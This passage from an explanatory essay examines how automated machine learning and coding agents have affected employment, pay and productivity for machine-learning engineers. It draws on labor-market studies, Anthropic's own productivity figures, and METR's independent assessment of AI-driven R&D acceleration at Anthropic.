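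The gap in the study's main result remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out computer occupations and technology firms, so something other than engineering jobs must be producing much of it. Their main classification would also make it difficult to isolate data scientists, because ADP matches job titles to a 2010 government list of occupations, and data scientists only got their own entry in the 2018 revision. About 30% of the records lack a job title, which the researchers filled in from the worker's other months where they could.

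Several factors besides AutoML affect the statistics on machine-learning jobs. Coding assistants speed up data cleaning and writing training programs, which take more of an engineer's time than tuning does. High interest rates discourage companies from starting projects that will pay off years later. The boom in AI investment encourages hiring, and the Bureau expects demand for AI systems to create many jobs in technical services. If a search tool let each engineer build 20% more models while demand for models rose by 50%, employment would still grow by 25% (1.5/1.2 = 1.25), and the total alone would not show the tool's effect.

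Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes the usual approach in the field, which is to compare employment trends with each occupation's exposure to AI or use of it. This approach assigns one number to each occupation, so it cannot distinguish hyperparameter search from chatbots when the same workers use both.

Job advertisements list the skills that employers want from junior and senior staff, but they have become harder to interpret. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite Wiles and Horton's 2025 work on how generative AI can lead employers to post more vacancies that they have less intention of filling. A rise in advertisements for people who can direct agents would therefore show what employers want to be seen asking for, but perhaps not whom they hire.

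### What engineers at the laboratories now do

AI laboratories are a more direct test, because their engineers build the systems that automate engineering and are usually the first to use them. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's staff wrote code themselves until 2023, then copied short pieces from chatbots, and later had coding agents edit whole files. Now the agents run code and hand hours of work to other agents, while engineers direct and review the work. Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average between 2021 and 2025.

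Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Even if all the code were equally useful, the gain would be less than eightfold, since engineers also do other work. If writing code had taken half an engineer's time and now went eight times as fast, the whole job would take 0.5 + 0.5/8 = 56% as long as before, making the engineer about 1.8 times as productive.

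In November, METR published an outside estimate of the effect on research. It had sent staff equal to about two and a half full-time people to Anthropic for eleven weeks, from mid-August to late October. They reviewed performance data for released and unreleased models, the computing power used for training, staffing data and employee surveys, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). They also interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

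The estimate rests on an index that combines a model's scores on many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of the report, Anthropic's scores on the index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

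METR guesses that about 80% of the speed-up came from AI, though it calls this estimate substantially uncertain and thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But it found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people.

Outsiders cannot check the central judgement. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers go faster. It also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and capabilities. METR disclosed that it used Anthropic's models for free but took no payment.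 It also disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80%. Researchers need processors to test their ideas, so a laboratory whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more processors for experiments. These are separate from the processors used for the final training run, whose growth METR had ruled out as the cause. Tadepalli uses a simple model in which

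progress = labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

If AI doubles the work researchers get done and compute stays the same, progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46. If compute also doubles, progress doubles. Tadepalli calculates that accounting for the extra compute brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. Some of the disagreement is about how to assign credit. If the company bought the processors because AI had given its researchers more ideas to test, one could reasonably credit AI with part of the speedup from those processors.

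### Hiring and pay at Anthropic

Faster progress per researcher could lead a laboratory to employ fewer researchers or more. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), which took the figure from the company's registration filing. The company spent $3.152 billion on personnel in the first half of the year. *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (Hale, 2026) puts the cost per employee at more than $100,000 a month. The filing roughly supports this, since $3.152 billion over six months is about $99,000 a month for each of the 5,300 employees, and the company probably had fewer staff in the spring, which would raise the average.

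"Wages" is misleading, though, because personnel costs normally include benefits, payroll taxes and shares as well as salaries, and the average covers sales staff and lawyers as well as engineers. It still suggests that a company that hands much of its coding to AI will pay a great deal for people. Engineers who can do what agents can't may have become more valuable, as the bottleneck theory predicts. But the company's revenue in those six months was about 14 times what it had been a year earlier, and a business growing that fast would bid for scarce staff whether or not it had automated their work. The total does not show how many junior engineers it hired, or how many it would have hired without the agents.

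### The record against the predictions

Economic theory suggested three broad possibilities for machine-learning engineers: fewer jobs, lower pay as more people entered the field, or higher pay for those who could do the remaining tasks.

The number of data scientists grew by about a fifth between 2023 and 2024, so conventional AutoML had not shrunk the occupation as a whole. It may still have had a smaller effect that rising demand hid. The official count ends too early to show how coding agents have affected employment.

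If tuning had been the barrier that kept less-skilled engineers out, we would expect automating it to bring more entrants and lower pay. The occupation gained workers, but their median pay rose. Among exposed occupations in general, the youngest workers fared worse, although a surge of newcomers with less training would probably have helped that group most. The record is therefore hard to reconcile with Google's 2018 picture of less-skilled engineers doing what once took a specialist, at least as a description of paid jobs. It doesn't cover the physician or shop owner who builds one model and never becomes a data scientist.

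The third possibility fits better. Pay has risen, experienced workers in exposed jobs have kept theirs, and firms have hired fewer beginners. A possible reason lies in the distinction Brynjolfsson and colleagues draw between codified knowledge, which people can learn from books, and tacit knowledge, which comes with practice. A textbook explains why to sample learning rates on a logarithmic scale, and software can apply the rule. But people have to work at a clinic to learn that it fills in its fee column only after a patient misses an appointment. Young workers have mostly codified knowledge, and their employment fell in occupations that depend on it.

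Even so, this version of the theory predicts flat or falling employment, but the number of data scientists rose. Growing demand for AI must be part of the explanation, and might also account for the higher pay. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) also reports that base pay in exposed jobs has hardly adjusted so far. Its measure excludes bonuses and shares, which can be a large part of a machine-learning engineer's pay.

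### Data that would separate the causes

A comparison of adopting teams with similar teams would estimate AutoML's effect on jobs as the difference between two changes:

effect = change in adopting teams − change in comparison teams.

If the adopting teams grow from 100 engineers to 110 while the comparison teams grow from 100 to 118, the estimated effect of adoption is eight fewer jobs, even though the adopting teams added ten.

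However, firms choose whether to adopt automated tuning, and the experienced teams that use it most may grow at a different rate even without it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues list further problems with studies of adopting firms, including poor records of who uses which tools and firms that change their hiring in anticipation of a tool. Adoption can also affect other firms. If an adopter wins customers from a competitor, it gains jobs that the competitor loses, and comparing the two firms counts the shift twice.

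When Google closed its AutoML service for text, it set the date, so customers did not choose when to lose the service. Researchers could compare hiring at those customers with hiring at customers who kept Google's AutoML service for tables. But Google sent the text customers to Gemini, so the comparison would measure the effect of replacing one kind of automation with another.

A large company could get better evidence by randomly assigning each of its teams a search tool, a coding agent, both or neither. This would separate the effect of AutoML from that of coding assistants, which no employment study has done, and interest rates and the investment boom would affect all four groups alike. If the size of a team typically varies by about 20% a year for unrelated reasons, the company would need roughly 250 teams in each group to detect a difference of 5 percentage points. The records of hours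 per task that Gans calls for would show an effect much sooner, because a manager can change an engineer's work within days but may wait for a resignation or the next budget to change the size of the team.
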